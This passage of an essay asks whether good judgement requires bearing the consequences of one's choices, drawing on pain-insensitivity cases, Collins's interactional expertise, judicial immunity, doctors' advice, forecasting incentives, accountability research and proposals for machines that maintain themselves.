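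A 2009 brain-imaging study by Danziger and others fits either explanation. According to *Walking a fine line*, an article on empathy in physicians, both patients and healthy people showed activity in two regions associated with empathy when they saw someone in pain. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that among patients only, higher empathy scores went with more activity in regions involved in taking another person's perspective. Danziger's team suggested that patients use perspective-taking to make up for the sensations they can't simulate. This is only a suggestion, because brain regions have many functions. If it is right, the patients reach a similar judgement in a different way, which contradicts the claim that there is no other way to get judgement.

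Someone may estimate another person's pain correctly without being moved by it. In the Macmillan book extract *The Stuff of Superheroes*, a man called Paul who has never felt pain says he has "a hard time showing empathy to someone who is in pain".

### Learning to avoid injury

These patients do much worse at protecting themselves. Small children with the condition often bite off their fingertips or the end of the tongue, according to GeneReviews, and almost all older patients have joint damage. Nagasako, Oaklander and Dworkin (2003) say in *Congenital insensitivity to pain* that many die in childhood because they fail to notice injuries and illnesses. Case reports also describe patients who do not try to stop a harmful event from happening again. Paul remembers standing in front of his parents and breaking his own fingers because they wouldn't give him crisps before dinner.

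This is weaker evidence than it looks that people need to suffer from their mistakes, because pain is also a fast signal that something is wrong. Someone who strains an ankle shifts her weight within a second or two. Someone who feels no pain may walk on a strained ankle for weeks, until a doctor sees the damage on an X-ray. She was spared the pain, but she also didn't learn about the injury when she could have acted on it.

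Congenital *indifference* to pain comes closer to separating the two, because people with this condition can perceive a painful stimulus but don't mind it. Nagasako and colleagues describe a five-year-old girl who could detect pinpricks, heat and cold, and whose nerves looked normal under the microscope. At first she grimaced and drew back from a pin or hot water, but she was indifferent if the doctors continued or repeated the stimulus. She had also had painless fractures. She got hurt despite having some of the information, which suggests that minding matters. But she is one child, and her doctors could not rule out other abnormalities. She may also have been too young to know what a sharp pin could do to her.

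Adults who can detect harm without feeling it as pain would make a better test, and some may exist. Ramirez, Habib and colleagues report detection without pain in *Null Mutation in SCN9A in which noxious stimuli can be detected*, in connection with a gene that often causes the usual condition. Researchers could test whether such people learn to look after themselves better than patients who notice no harm at all.

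In the meantime, families and doctors supply the missing information. Human Disease Genes' *clinical characteristics*, a guide to the SCN9A form of the condition, advises teaching the child about it and informing carers after injuries. GeneReviews recommends that specialists examine patients' eyes, teeth, bones and joints. These measures evidently don't fully replace pain, because the joint damage is still so common. But people do learn, as Paul did. He still doesn't know what a broken finger feels like, yet he now counts breaking his fingers among the "stupid things" he did as a child.

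### Collins among the physicists

From the mid-1990s, Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. By the end of the decade he found that he could join in their technical arguments, although he was not a physicist. He called this ability "interactional expertise". It means command of a field's language, including the judgements people express in it, gained by talking with those who do the work rather than by doing it.

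Collins thinks fluent talk is itself a practice full of unstated knowledge, so learning it takes long immersion rather than reading up on the facts. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) accept that conversation can't teach anyone to do the work. But they hold that it can give someone an understanding as good as a practitioner's "when it comes to making technical judgements". If so, people can judge well in a field without bearing its consequences.

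Their best example is an argument from 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, then director of LIGO, an American project to build detectors with four-kilometre arms. Such a detector picks up a wave by measuring a tiny change in the length of its arms. Barish said that a prototype with 40-metre arms had already reduced the noise almost enough. In an arm a hundred times longer, the same disturbance is a hundred times smaller relative to the arm's length, so he thought only engineering work remained.

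Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", a way to get more light into the machine that the full-size detector would need. It had not. He then asked whether adding it could introduce new sources of noise. Barish agreed that it could, but said that such noise was merely technical and that dealing with it would take hard work rather than new science.

Collins had found a real gap in the argument without ever building a detector, though he relied on the doubts of a disaffected LIGO scientist and on what a former director had said about unexpected noise. He did less well when he later tried to work out some principles of data analysis himself. He ended up in another heated dispute with the physicists, and Collins and Evans call the attempt futile and perhaps misguided. Talking with the experts seems to have made him good at weighing their arguments, but perhaps not at producing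 his own.

### The imitation games

Collins and his colleagues tested the idea with a version of the imitation game, from which Alan Turing developed his test for machines. A judge who has a particular ability or experience questions two hidden people, one who shares it and one who pretends to, and tries to tell which is which.

In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, by Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), colour-blind people pretended to have normal colour vision. The researchers expected them to do well because they had heard other people talk about colour all their lives. For comparison, people with normal vision pretended to be colour-blind, and people without perfect pitch pretended to have it. Few of them had spent long among people who talk about colour-blindness or perfect pitch from experience. The judges couldn't distinguish the colour-blind participants from people with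 normal colour vision, but they could pick out pretenders who hadn't spent long among such people.

Collins and Evans then tested people who had been blind since very early in life. They did not really believe their own hypothesis and were looking for where it would fail. To their surprise, the blind players passed as well.

Collins also took the test, posing as a gravitational-wave physicist. He and a real one answered the same written questions, and nine researchers in the field compared the answers. Seven could not tell which was the physicist, and two chose Collins. The rules helped him a good deal. They excluded mathematics, and with it much of what physicists do, as well as personal questions, such as who his doctoral supervisor was. The organisers also edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style and told the judges to attend to the substance.

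The games measure whether someone can pass as an expert, which is not quite the same as judging well. If most physicists are wrong about something, a player does best by repeating their mistake. Someone who can talk like an expert may also fail to apply what he knows in a particular case. A colour-blind man may be able to explain why a red tie would look wrong at a funeral and still take a red one from the drawer, like Aristotle's man who knows that white meat is healthy but can't tell which meats are white. But the colour-blind man makes this mistake because of his eyesight, which embarrassment at the funeral would not correct.

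The physicists' language also had to come from people who did the work. Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, says that a community's language depends on the bodies of its members, even though one member can learn it without having such a body. Collins and Evans add that a person's command of the language would probably fade or become distorted without contact with people who do the work. A defender of the acquisition claim could fall back on the weaker claim that *somebody* must have borne the consequences, even if most of those who judge have not. But the physicists mainly contributed what they had found out by running detectors, and they could have found out how noisy a machine was whether or not the result upset them.

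### The dispute over Madeleine

Collins first worked out this view in an argument about Madeleine, a woman the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). She was about sixty, blind from birth, and had cerebral palsy. She had never used her hands, even to read Braille. Her family had looked after her all her life, and she had learned mostly from books read to her. Sacks found her highly intelligent and a fluent talker.

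Hubert Dreyfus had argued that computers lack intelligence because they lack bodies. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher who was trying to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, used Madeleine's case against this argument. Lenat thought that if Madeleine could learn so much while doing so little with her body, a human-like body can't be necessary for language.

Dreyfus replied that Madeleine did have a human body. It had a front and a back, for example, so words such as "ahead" and "behind" meant something to her. Collins agreed with Lenat that one person can become fluent with very little bodily ability, but he denied that this helped computers. In his view, she succeeded because she grew up among people who talked to her, and computers can't be brought into a society in this way. If a lion cub could talk and people brought it up, he argued, it would learn what a chair is even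 though its legs don't bend for sitting, because its friends would all be people who sit.

The dispute went on for years. In *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), the philosopher Evan Selinger granted that Collins's evidence was valuable, while Dreyfus still insisted that full understanding requires bodily engagement. In *Collins's incorrect depiction of Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence* (2008), Selinger complained that Collins had wrongly portrayed Dreyfus as an opponent of every possible kind of AI.

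They were arguing about bodies, but Madeleine is at least as interesting as a test of whether judgement requires living with consequences. Other people had made most of her decisions for sixty years, so she had had few chances to live with the results of her own. If people learn judgement that way, she should have had unusually little of it. But Sacks's account is better evidence of how she talked than of how well she decided. Collins and Evans concede that he is not a reliable source on this question, because he wanted to show that she could learn to use her hands. She did learn, and she went on to become a sculptor.

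### Judging pain while in pain

Some evidence suggests that people judge suffering differently when they feel it. *What Constitutes Torture?* (Nordgren and colleagues, 2011) reports four experiments on how people judge harsh interrogation methods. People feeling even a mild version of the pain a method causes were more likely to call it torture or unethical. In one experiment, some participants held an arm in iced water while they judged the use of cold on prisoners.

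The effect faded quickly. People who had put an arm in the iced water about ten minutes before giving their views were no more severe than people who had felt no cold that day. They almost certainly still remembered how the cold felt, but this made no detectable difference once their arms had warmed up. The experiment therefore supports a role for what people feel at the moment of judging, but it counts against the view that past suffering lastingly improves judgement.

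The cold-water experiment gives little support to the exercise claim either. The people with cold arms had nothing at stake, since nobody was going to interrogate them and their answers would not change the water's temperature. Their discomfort worked more like a reminder than a consequence of what they answered.

The difference between the groups does not by itself show which judged better, because people in pain might exaggerate. Nordgren and colleagues examined this in their fourth experiment and concluded that the people who were not in pain had underestimated it. If that is right, comfortable officials will tend to permit too much. But an official who has read the research can allow for her bias without feeling the pain herself, just as a driver who knows that her speedometer reads low can correct for it.

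Other attempts to change people's own pain have given mixed results. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* (2017) supports the idea that present feeling matters, though a weaker brain response need not mean a worse judgement. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* (2021) describes a trial in which a fake painkilling gel reduced the pain 45 people reported in their right hand, but they felt no less empathy for people pictured with an injured right hand.

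### Whether judgement carries over from elsewhere

A defender of the acquisition claim can say that all these people, like a doctor trained only on other doctors' cases, did not start from nothing. Paul could not feel a broken finger, but he could badly want crisps and not get them. Patients like him mind having a bone set wrongly or missing a summer in hospital. GeneReviews says that they probably cry when they are upset, and that a few have pain that arises in the nerves themselves. Colour-blind people have regretted many choices that had nothing to do with colour. Collins had a career and had surely been wrong in public before he met a physicist. Even Madeleine could say something unkind to her family and be sorry afterwards.

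On this view, people carry a general capacity for judgement from one field to another, which might include a sense of what it is for something to matter or a habit of checking before it is too late. They then only have to learn the facts of the new field, from talk and books. Danziger's finding about empathy fits this view quite well, since the patients who rated other people's pain higher may have been those who drew most on their other feelings.

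The reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the claim about particular fields. If Collins could bring judgement from sociology to physics and needed only information to apply it there, a person may have good medical judgement without ever having worried about a patient.

The patients' history of disappointment and regret also explains less about their ratings than it seems to, because it was the same for every task. They did about as well as healthy people with written descriptions and faces, and did worse only with the clips, which gave them no words or expressions to go on. The tasks differed in the information they provided. A general capacity for such feelings may still have been necessary for all three, but the study provides no evidence of that, because everyone in it had this capacity.

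That difficulty applies to all research on people. Refuting the acquisition claim in its most general form would require a person who judges well but has never borne *any* consequence of *any* choice. But a child starts to bear consequences when she throws her toy out of the cot and can't get it back. By the time a researcher can test her judgement, she has borne consequences thousands of times. Nobody could ethically bring up a child without such experiences, and if someone did, the child would miss so much else that her poor judgement would prove little.

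Human cases alone can't refute the general claim or do much to confirm it, because everyone has borne the consequences of their own choices. That includes people with bad judgement, such as Elliot, who bore more than most after his operation. Everyone with good judgement has also had years of information about how their own and other people's choices turn out. As long as people who bear consequences also get this information, we can't tell from human cases which is necessary for judgement.

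## Judges, doctors and forecasters who do not bear the result

Everyone has borne the consequences of some choices, but people often judge matters in which they have nothing to gain or lose. A judge sends a stranger to prison, a doctor recommends an operation she won't undergo, and a forecaster gives the odds of a war in a country he will never visit. If the exercise claim is true, such people should judge badly, or at least worse than they would with something at stake. But lawyers have long assumed that judges decide better when they have nothing at stake.

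### The judge's own case

In 376 AD a Roman imperial decree forbade people to decide their own cases, and English judges later made this a basic rule of fair procedure. They enforce it even when nobody suspects bias. In 1852 the House of Lords ruled that Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, should not have heard a canal company's case because he owned shares in the company, although nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him.

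This rule excludes judges who have a stake in who wins. People who want decision-makers to have something to lose usually mean that they should have a stake in being right. A judge with no shares could have that second kind of stake if the losing party could sue her for her mistakes, but American law also bars such suits.

The classic authority on judicial immunity is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bradley v. Fisher*, from its 1871 term. Fisher presided over John Surratt's trial for the murder of Abraham Lincoln, then struck one of Surratt's lawyers, Bradley, off the court's roll, saying that Bradley had threatened him. Bradley sued, but Justice Field held that the suit was barred because a judge must be free to act on his own convictions "without apprehension of personal consequences to himself".

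Field pointed out that in the hardest cases the evidence conflicts and the law is in doubt. He thought losing parties in these cases feel the decision most keenly and are quickest to suspect the judge's motives. If they could sue, judges would have most to fear in the cases that rules and facts don't settle. Field also expected that judges who could be sued would protect themselves by keeping a complete record of the evidence and arguments in every case. Doctors do something similar when they order a test mainly in case the patient sues.

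Judicial immunity covers even malicious or corrupt decisions, unless the judge clearly had no power over that kind of case. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), a judge approved a mother's request to sterilise her fifteen-year-old daughter, who thought she was having her appendix out. The Supreme Court held that the daughter could not sue him.

Stengel (2012), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Makes Absolutely No Sense*, criticises judges' absolute immunity from lawsuits in light of Pennsylvania's "Kids-for-Cash" scandal. Two judges had taken money from people behind a private juvenile detention centre, and one of the judges sent many children into detention, often for trivial offences. The threat of a lawsuit might have deterred them, but nobody thinks they were unable to tell which children belonged in detention. They were dishonest and had a personal stake in the outcome.

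In *Accountability and Coercion*, Huber and Gordon (2004) studied 22,095 criminal sentences in Pennsylvania, where trial judges must periodically face the voters. They argued that voters notice a sentence that is too light more readily than one that is too heavy. As they predicted, judges gave longer sentences as their elections approached. Huber and Gordon attributed at least 1,800 extra years of imprisonment to this effect. The crimes did not become worse as elections approached, so the judges' stake seems to have moved them away from what they would otherwise have thought right.

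A defender of the exercise claim can reply that judges with immunity still have plenty at stake. A higher court may overturn their decisions, and legislators can impeach them. Field wrote that hard cases often give a judge "a painful sense of responsibility", and he wanted to remove the lawsuits without removing that feeling. Judicial immunity therefore counts against the idea that good judgement requires personal liability for errors, but it is no evidence that people judge well when they feel nothing. A judge can also have that sense of responsibility before her decision has had any consequences.

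### The Roman judge who had to pay

A Roman judge could "make the case his own" and become liable, but the rule that the second-century jurist Gaius describes in The Latin Library's *Fourth Commentary* is rather narrow. A judge received written instructions called a formula. If the formula named a definite sum, such as 10,000 sesterces, and the judge ordered the defendant to pay more or less, he made the case his own. If it set no limit, he could award any amount. So in Gaius's examples the judge risked liability for departing from a rule, but not for using his own judgement to set the amount.

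Other grounds for liability were also procedural. According to *Remedy of prohibition against Roman judges in civil trials*, a layman appointed to hear a single case could be liable if he gave no decision, and apparently also if he gave one when the law required him to adjourn.

The version in Justinian's *Institutes*, a sixth-century textbook reproduced in The Roman Law Library's *Book IV*, is much harsher. A judge who gave an unjust or partial decision owed a penalty even if he had erred from ignorance. This rule, which is close to the one Nesbitt cited in favour of accountability, made judges answerable for bad judgement as well as for ignoring instructions. No one can now measure whether it made them judge better.

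### The impartial spectator

The philosophical case for detachment owes most to Adam Smith. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he argues that a person should examine her conduct as an impartial spectator would, an imagined third party with no special connection to anyone involved. He thinks people need the spectator because a personal stake distorts their sense of proportion. A man who expects to lose his little finger tomorrow won't sleep tonight, but he would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed up China. Yet he would be horrified to sacrifice all those lives to save his finger. Smith attributes this horror to the spectator the man imagines within himself, because the man feels more strongly about his finger than about the deaths.

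He also explains why living with a bad choice may teach people less than they expect. Before they act, passion prevents them from seeing the situation as an outsider would. Afterwards they are calm enough to do so, but they often avoid it because it is unpleasant to think badly of oneself. He compares a man who examines his own faults to a surgeon whose hand doesn't tremble when he operates on himself. On this account, suffering for a bad choice gives people a reason to avoid the information they could learn from. The doctor who dreads finding out that her patient relapsed may stop reading the monthly list.

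Adam Smith's impartial spectator still sympathises with the people involved, though less intensely than they feel for themselves. Smith would therefore have agreed with Haugeland that a judge must be able to care about things. He denies only that she should have a special interest in the case before her.

The political theorist Hannah Arendt also favoured the onlooker in her 1970 lectures on Kant's political philosophy. She argued that spectators can see the whole play, while an actor sees only his own part and depends on the audience's opinion of him. Her main example was Kant's response to the French Revolution. He admired the onlookers' sympathy and thought the Revolution's significance lay more in their reaction than in what the revolutionaries did.

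But Kant also held that revolution was always wrong. As Arendt recognised, his judgement as a spectator would not have helped someone decide whether to join in. Her argument therefore applies best to people assessing what has already happened, such as historians or members of a tribunal, whereas a doctor must decide whether to discharge a patient before anyone knows the outcome. In earlier essays, Arendt had described judgement as something people use while taking part in politics, by imagining how an issue looks from other people's positions. People can judge in this way without being onlookers and without having to suffer for their errors.

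### Doctors who would choose differently for themselves

Doctors give advice about choices whose results they won't bear, so researchers can ask whether they would choose the same for themselves. Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011), in *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves*, surveyed American primary care doctors. They asked each doctor to consider one of two illnesses, randomly assigning them either to imagine being the patient or to advise one.

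In the colon cancer case, the doctors chose between two operations. Each would cure 80 patients in 100 without complications. With the first, the remaining 20 would die. With the second, 16 would die and four would survive with a complication, such as chronic diarrhoea or a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen for waste). Discover's *When the doctor is a patient* reports that, among the 242 doctors who replied, 37.8% chose the operation with more deaths and fewer complications for themselves, but only 24.5% recommended it to a patient.

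The other case was a dangerous strain of bird flu, for which a treatment would make death from the flu less likely but had serious risks. Of nearly 700 doctors who replied, about 63% would have refused it for themselves, and about 49% advised a patient against it.

The cancer case gives some reason to think that the advisers judged better. Anyone who would rather live with any of the complications than die should prefer the operation with fewer deaths. In earlier research by Ubel and others, most people said they would rather live with the complications, yet around half chose the deadlier operation. Doctors who imagined being the patient made this apparent mistake more often than doctors advising someone else, perhaps because a colostomy is easier to picture than a four-point difference in the death rate.

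Ubel himself was more cautious, warning that things other than emotion can bias a doctor's advice (American Medical News, 2011). A surgeon, for instance, might lean towards surgery even if the patient has better options. *Do surgeons treat their patients like they would treat themselves* found a small difference in that direction. Across 21 cases, surgeons recommended surgery for a patient 44.2% of the time and chose it for themselves 38.5% of the time. They were also slightly more confident when deciding for themselves.

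Advising others doesn't always push people in the same direction either. *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment* asked doctors and healthy members of the public about an intensive cancer drug with a 1% chance of benefit. Among doctors, 7% would have taken it themselves and 3% would have recommended it, compared with 10% and 21% among the public. We can't say which group judged better in which role without an independent way to tell whether the drug was worth taking.

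Doctors may sometimes choose more wisely for themselves than for their patients. *Physicians' views and knowledge on the antibiotic treatment of pneumonia* describes an Israeli survey about feeding tubes for people with advanced dementia. More than two thirds of the doctors would not have wanted a tube if they were the patient. The paper suggests that doctors treating others respond to social norms, their workplace and the patient's family, and feel free of these pressures when they decide for themselves. If so, the adviser does have something at stake, and she may judge worse because she has to answer to so many people.

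All these results come from questionnaires. Ubel's team used invented cases to keep habit and past experience from affecting the answers, according to Sleep Review's *Making a recommendation changes how doctors think about medical choices*. None of the doctors in his survey was going to have either operation, so neither group had anything at stake. The survey compares two points of view, and real illness might change doctors' choices much more than a change in point of view does.

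### Other people's quarrels

In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, the psychologists Grossmann and Kross (2014) found a similar difference in how people think about personal conflicts. They named it after the biblical king who gave excellent advice to others but managed his own life badly. They began with 104 University of Michigan students who were in relationships. Half imagined that their partner had admitted to being unfaithful, and half imagined that a close friend's partner had. The students then answered questions about what they didn't know, whether to look for a compromise, how others saw the matter, and how many ways events might turn out.

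The researchers combined the answers into one score for "wise reasoning", with an overall average near zero. Students thinking about the friend averaged 0.49, and those thinking about themselves averaged −0.51. Whose problem the students considered accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores, a large effect for a psychology experiment.

In a second experiment, with 120 students, some of those imagining their own partner's affair thought about it in the third person, using their own names. A woman called Anna would ask herself, "Why is Anna feeling this way?" These students scored about as well as those considering a friend's situation. The problem was still their own, so the lower scores others got on their own problems seem to have come from how they looked at them. Someone with a stake can apparently judge as a spectator would by taking up the spectator's position, which is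 more or less what Adam Smith recommended.

In a third experiment, 469 American adults, some aged 20 to 40 and others aged 60 to 80, imagined a betrayal involving friends or family. The older people had lived with the results of their choices for about forty years longer, but they reasoned no more wisely about their own troubles than the younger people did. Both age groups reasoned differently about their own problems and other people's, though the difference was smaller than among the students.

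These scores measure a way of thinking rather than the quality of decisions, and some of the questions are debatable. A person who doesn't seek a compromise with an unfaithful partner may be deciding well, and she may feel less need for more information because she knows her own relationship. Grossmann and Kross call for research on real conflicts instead of imagined ones. Their results make it unlikely that this kind of thinking requires a personal stake, but don't show that detached people make better choices in life.

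### Paying people to be right

Economists can give people a stake in being right by paying for correct answers. Enke and colleagues (2023) did this on an unusual scale in *Cognitive Biases*, with more than 1,200 students in Nairobi. They set problems that people reliably get wrong. In one well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Other problems tested whether students ignored background frequencies or let an irrelevant number influence an estimate.

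Some students could win an ordinary laboratory payment, and others could win a hundred times as much, more than a month's income. Students offered the larger payment spent about 40% longer on the problems. Their answers improved slightly on some tasks and not at all on others, and even the larger payment came nowhere near removing the errors. Experts asked to predict the results expected larger improvements.

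The students evidently cared about the money, since they spent extra time. But someone who doesn't realise that background frequencies matter can spend twice as long on a problem and still ignore them. Very large stakes can also harm performance. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, Ariely and colleagues (2009) offered villagers in India as much as half a year's typical spending for doing well at games of memory, creativity and motor skill. Those playing for the largest sums generally did worst.

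These experiments used short problems with known answers, but judgement often involves finding the relevant facts, which forecasting tests better. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 when a team wins trades at 65 cents, traders collectively give the team roughly a 65% chance. Traders lose money when they are wrong, so one might expect these prices to be accurate.

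In *Prediction Markets*, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues (2004) tested whether betting real money makes forecasts more accurate. They compared forecasts of 208 American football games on TradeSports, where people bet real money, and NewsFutures, where they bet play money. The two were about equally accurate. In both, the average favourite's price implied about a 65% chance of winning, and favourites won about two thirds of the time. Both markets also did better than nearly all of the almost 2,000 people in a forecasting contest on the same games.

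The researchers suggested that two effects may have cancelled each other out. Real money gives people more reason to look for information. But anyone with a large bank balance can move a real-money market, while in a play-money market the traders with the most to bet are those who have predicted well before. The NewsFutures traders also had something at stake, because they could use their winnings to bid for a few prizes and could build a reputation on the site. Football is also analysed so much in public that traders may have little left to find out. Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) compared both kinds of market on subjects outside sport and found that real money produced significantly more accurate prices. Having money at stake probably helps when people have to search for the answer, but the play-money traders were exercising some judgement too.

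A score can do part of the work of money. Many forecasting tournaments use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Low scores are good. Suppose a forecaster believes that an election has a 70% chance of ending in a change of government. If she says 70%, her expected score is

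0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

If she exaggerates and says 100%, her average score is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse. She does best on average by reporting what she believes. In the Good Judgment Project, a tournament funded by American intelligence agencies from 2011, volunteers received a modest fee that didn't depend on their accuracy. Some of them forecast wars and elections remarkably well year after year. They presumably enjoyed scoring well, but they didn't have to live in the countries they made forecasts about.

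### Taleb and other people's money

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, makes the best-known case on the other side in *Skin in the Game* (2018), arguing that people who don't suffer for their errors keep making them. He criticises Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury secretary who received more than $100 million from Citibank in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis. When the bank needed a public rescue, Rubin kept the money and taxpayers bore the losses. Taleb says much the same of commentators who repeatedly recommend disastrous foreign wars from the safety of their offices.

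There is good evidence that people serve themselves better than they serve their clients. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, studied about 100,000 house sales near Chicago, including about 3,300 in which an estate agent was selling her own home. After allowing for differences between the houses, they found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market nine and a half days longer. This is because agents gain little by holding out for a higher price on a client's house. If waiting another week would raise the price by $10,000, an agent who personally keeps 1.5% of the sale would gain $150 on a client's house, compared with nearly all of the $10,000 on her own.

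This supports Taleb on the point that matters most to a client. But the agent who sold her own house well already knew when it was worth waiting, and her commission gave her little reason to use that judgement for someone else. A defender of the exercise claim can fairly answer that she still didn't judge well for the client, which is true if she never considered whether to wait. If she saw that waiting would bring a higher price and advised a quick sale anyway, she judged the sale correctly and gave dishonest advice.

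People also take different risks with money that isn't theirs. In *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion* (Andersson et al., 2016), a large sample of Danes chose between gambles for themselves or for someone else. They took more risk for others when losses were possible, but chose the same way in both roles when nobody could lose money. Most people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and turn down favourable bets because of it. The researchers suggest that this is an emotional bias, which weakens when the loss would fall on someone else. A detached adviser might therefore make better decisions for a client with plenty of savings, but perhaps not for a client who could be ruined by a single loss.

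### Having to justify a decision

Answerability need not involve money. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed many psychology experiments in which people expected to explain a judgement to someone. They found that accountability made people think more carefully and self-critically only under rather special conditions. People needed to learn, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain themselves. They also needed to be unaware of their audience's views, and to believe that the audience was well informed, wanted accuracy, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared how they reached their judgement.

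People who have to justify their judgements tend to say what their audience wants to hear if they know its views, and to defend what they decided if they have already committed themselves. In one of Tetlock's experiments, students who read evidence about a murder case gave too much weight to whatever they read first, unless they knew beforehand that they would have to justify their verdict. Students who found out only after reading the evidence made the mistake as much as those who never had to justify a verdict. This suggests that accountability helped people take in the evidence but couldn't correct a first impression afterwards.

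Careful thought can make a judgement worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked people to predict a student's grades from how many hours he studied, and added irrelevant facts about him. Such facts usually make predictions less accurate, because people then give less weight to the useful information. People who expected to justify their predictions were more affected than those who did not, probably because they tried to use everything they were told.

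It also matters whether people must show that they decided sensibly (process accountability) or that things turned out well (outcome accountability). A hospital that uses process accountability would ask the doctor whether she noticed her patient's slow answers and what she made of them. One that uses outcome accountability would ask only whether he came back. Simonson and Staw (1992) had business students put money into a product that then did badly. Those who expected others to assess how they made their decisions were less inclined to put more money into it than those who expected to answer for the results.

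Many psychologists concluded that process accountability, in which people answer for their reasoning and not for how things turned out, was better than outcome accountability. That is a problem for the view that judgement needs consequences. *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (Chang and colleagues, 2017) complicates the psychologists' conclusion. The researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for process, outcomes, both or neither during a ten-month tournament. All the accountable groups did better than the group that answered for neither. Forecasters who answered for outcomes were more accurate than those who answered for process, and their advantage grew over time, but those who answered for process were better at sharing knowledge that helped other people forecast.

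This is probably the best experimental evidence that answering for results improves judgement. Forecasters got results often enough, and scores fair enough, to learn from them over many months, whereas most of the earlier experiments lasted under an hour. But having to answer for their scores also gave forecasters more reason to study them, so the pressure may have worked by making people use information that others ignored. Forecasters who did not have to answer for their scores still made forecasts, though a little less well, which fits the weaker claim that consequences help judgement.

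### Better deciders and better decisions

The phrase "skin in the game" covers two different effects. People who will bear the consequences of a mistake may work harder and give more honest advice. Bearing consequences also removes bad decision-makers over time, as when an investor loses all his money and can no longer invest. Taleb stresses this second effect and thinks systems improve mainly by removing people who do badly. His example is that bad pilots die in crashes, which raises the average skill of those still flying even though the pilots who died learned nothing.

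A group's average judgement can improve even if no member's judgement does. Suppose 50 fund managers are right about the market 70% of the time and another 50 are right half the time, so the average is 60%. Every year, those who are wrong lose their jobs. After three years, about 17 of the better managers remain (50 × 0.7³) and about six of the others (50 × 0.5³). The average has risen to about 65% because the weaker managers were more likely to lose their jobs. But about 33 of the 50 better managers have also lost theirs because they were unlucky at least once.

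This is a good reason to want institutions that eventually remove people who decide badly. But being removable isn't a condition of judgement, since the better managers were already better on the day they started. The people removed don't need to suffer, either. A newspaper could quietly stop publishing the forecasters with the worst records, or an engineer could keep the more accurate of two programs and delete the other. Selection of this kind requires only a record of how the choices turned out and the power to replace whoever made them.

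Effort and honesty are more relevant to the exercise claim, because they affect what someone does on a particular occasion. A skilled but lazy doctor won't notice that her patient is slower than yesterday if she doesn't look. If only fear of a tribunal could make her look, she would need something at stake to judge well. But people have other reasons to make an effort. Judges with immunity work through difficult evidence, and volunteers spend evenings researching foreign elections to improve their forecasting scores. Whether a machine needs a stake depends on what would go wrong without one. It has no commission that rewards a quick sale unless somebody builds one in, but it may have other faults, which a penalty might or might not correct.

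## Machines given something to lose

Several philosophers and scientists think that writing a penalty into a machine's program would not give it a stake in its decisions. In their view, results can be good or bad for something only if it has to keep itself going and could fail. Living things meet this condition, and a few researchers have tried to build machines that meet it too. Their work offers a way to test whether anything can be good or bad for a machine, and whether a machine would judge better if something were.

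### Metabolism and need

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the argument its classic form in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Unlike a stone, which keeps the same matter, an animal has to keep replacing its own, and it dies if it stops eating or breathing. Its existence therefore depends on what it does, and Jonas thought that this is how need and concern arise. He contrasted animals with the homing torpedo, which early theorists of feedback had described as purposeful. The torpedo corrects its course when it drifts off target, but it doesn't need to hit anything, and the purpose belongs to the people who fired it.

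The "enactive" school in philosophy and cognitive science built on Jonas. Evan Thompson, in *Mind in Life* (2007), uses the example of bacteria that swim towards higher concentrations of sugar. Sugar is food only for something that can live on it, so the bacterium's own way of staying alive makes some parts of its surroundings matter to it. Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out that keeping oneself going either succeeds or fails, which doesn't explain how a situation could be slightly worse for an organism. He added that the organism must also detect when it is heading towards the limits of what it can survive, and act to turn back. A candle flame keeps itself going by drawing up fresh wax, but it can't detect that it is close to going out and act to prevent it.

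This may well explain how things first come to matter to an organism, but judgement requires much more. A bacterium can die, yet it shows no judgement that anyone would want to rely on. The argument also concerns an organism's own survival, while people mostly need judgement about other things. The doctor's metabolism gives her a reason to eat but not to check an old man's chart again. An enactivist can reply that her concern for patients grew out of simpler concerns, in evolution and in her own childhood. That is plausible as an account of how people came to care about others, but it leaves open whether an engineer could produce that care without the simpler concerns.

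### A body that can be damaged

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio turned the argument into a design proposal in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They start from the common idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and ask whose goals these are. They propose that a machine should have its own overriding goal of preserving itself, and should pursue it through homeostasis, by keeping its internal states within the limits it needs to keep working. They regard feelings as the mind's expression of how life in the body is going. A machine that regulated itself in a similar way might acquire an equivalent of feelings, and might then care about what it does.

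Man and Damasio look to soft robotics for the machine's body. Engineers have made electronic skins that detect damage in several places, and materials that mend themselves. A soft body can be slightly damaged and recover, which gives the machine more to regulate than a rigid body that either works or breaks. Man and Damasio predict that such machines would have equivalents of feeling and would work better across a range of environments. Engineers can test how well the machines work without settling whether they have equivalents of feeling.

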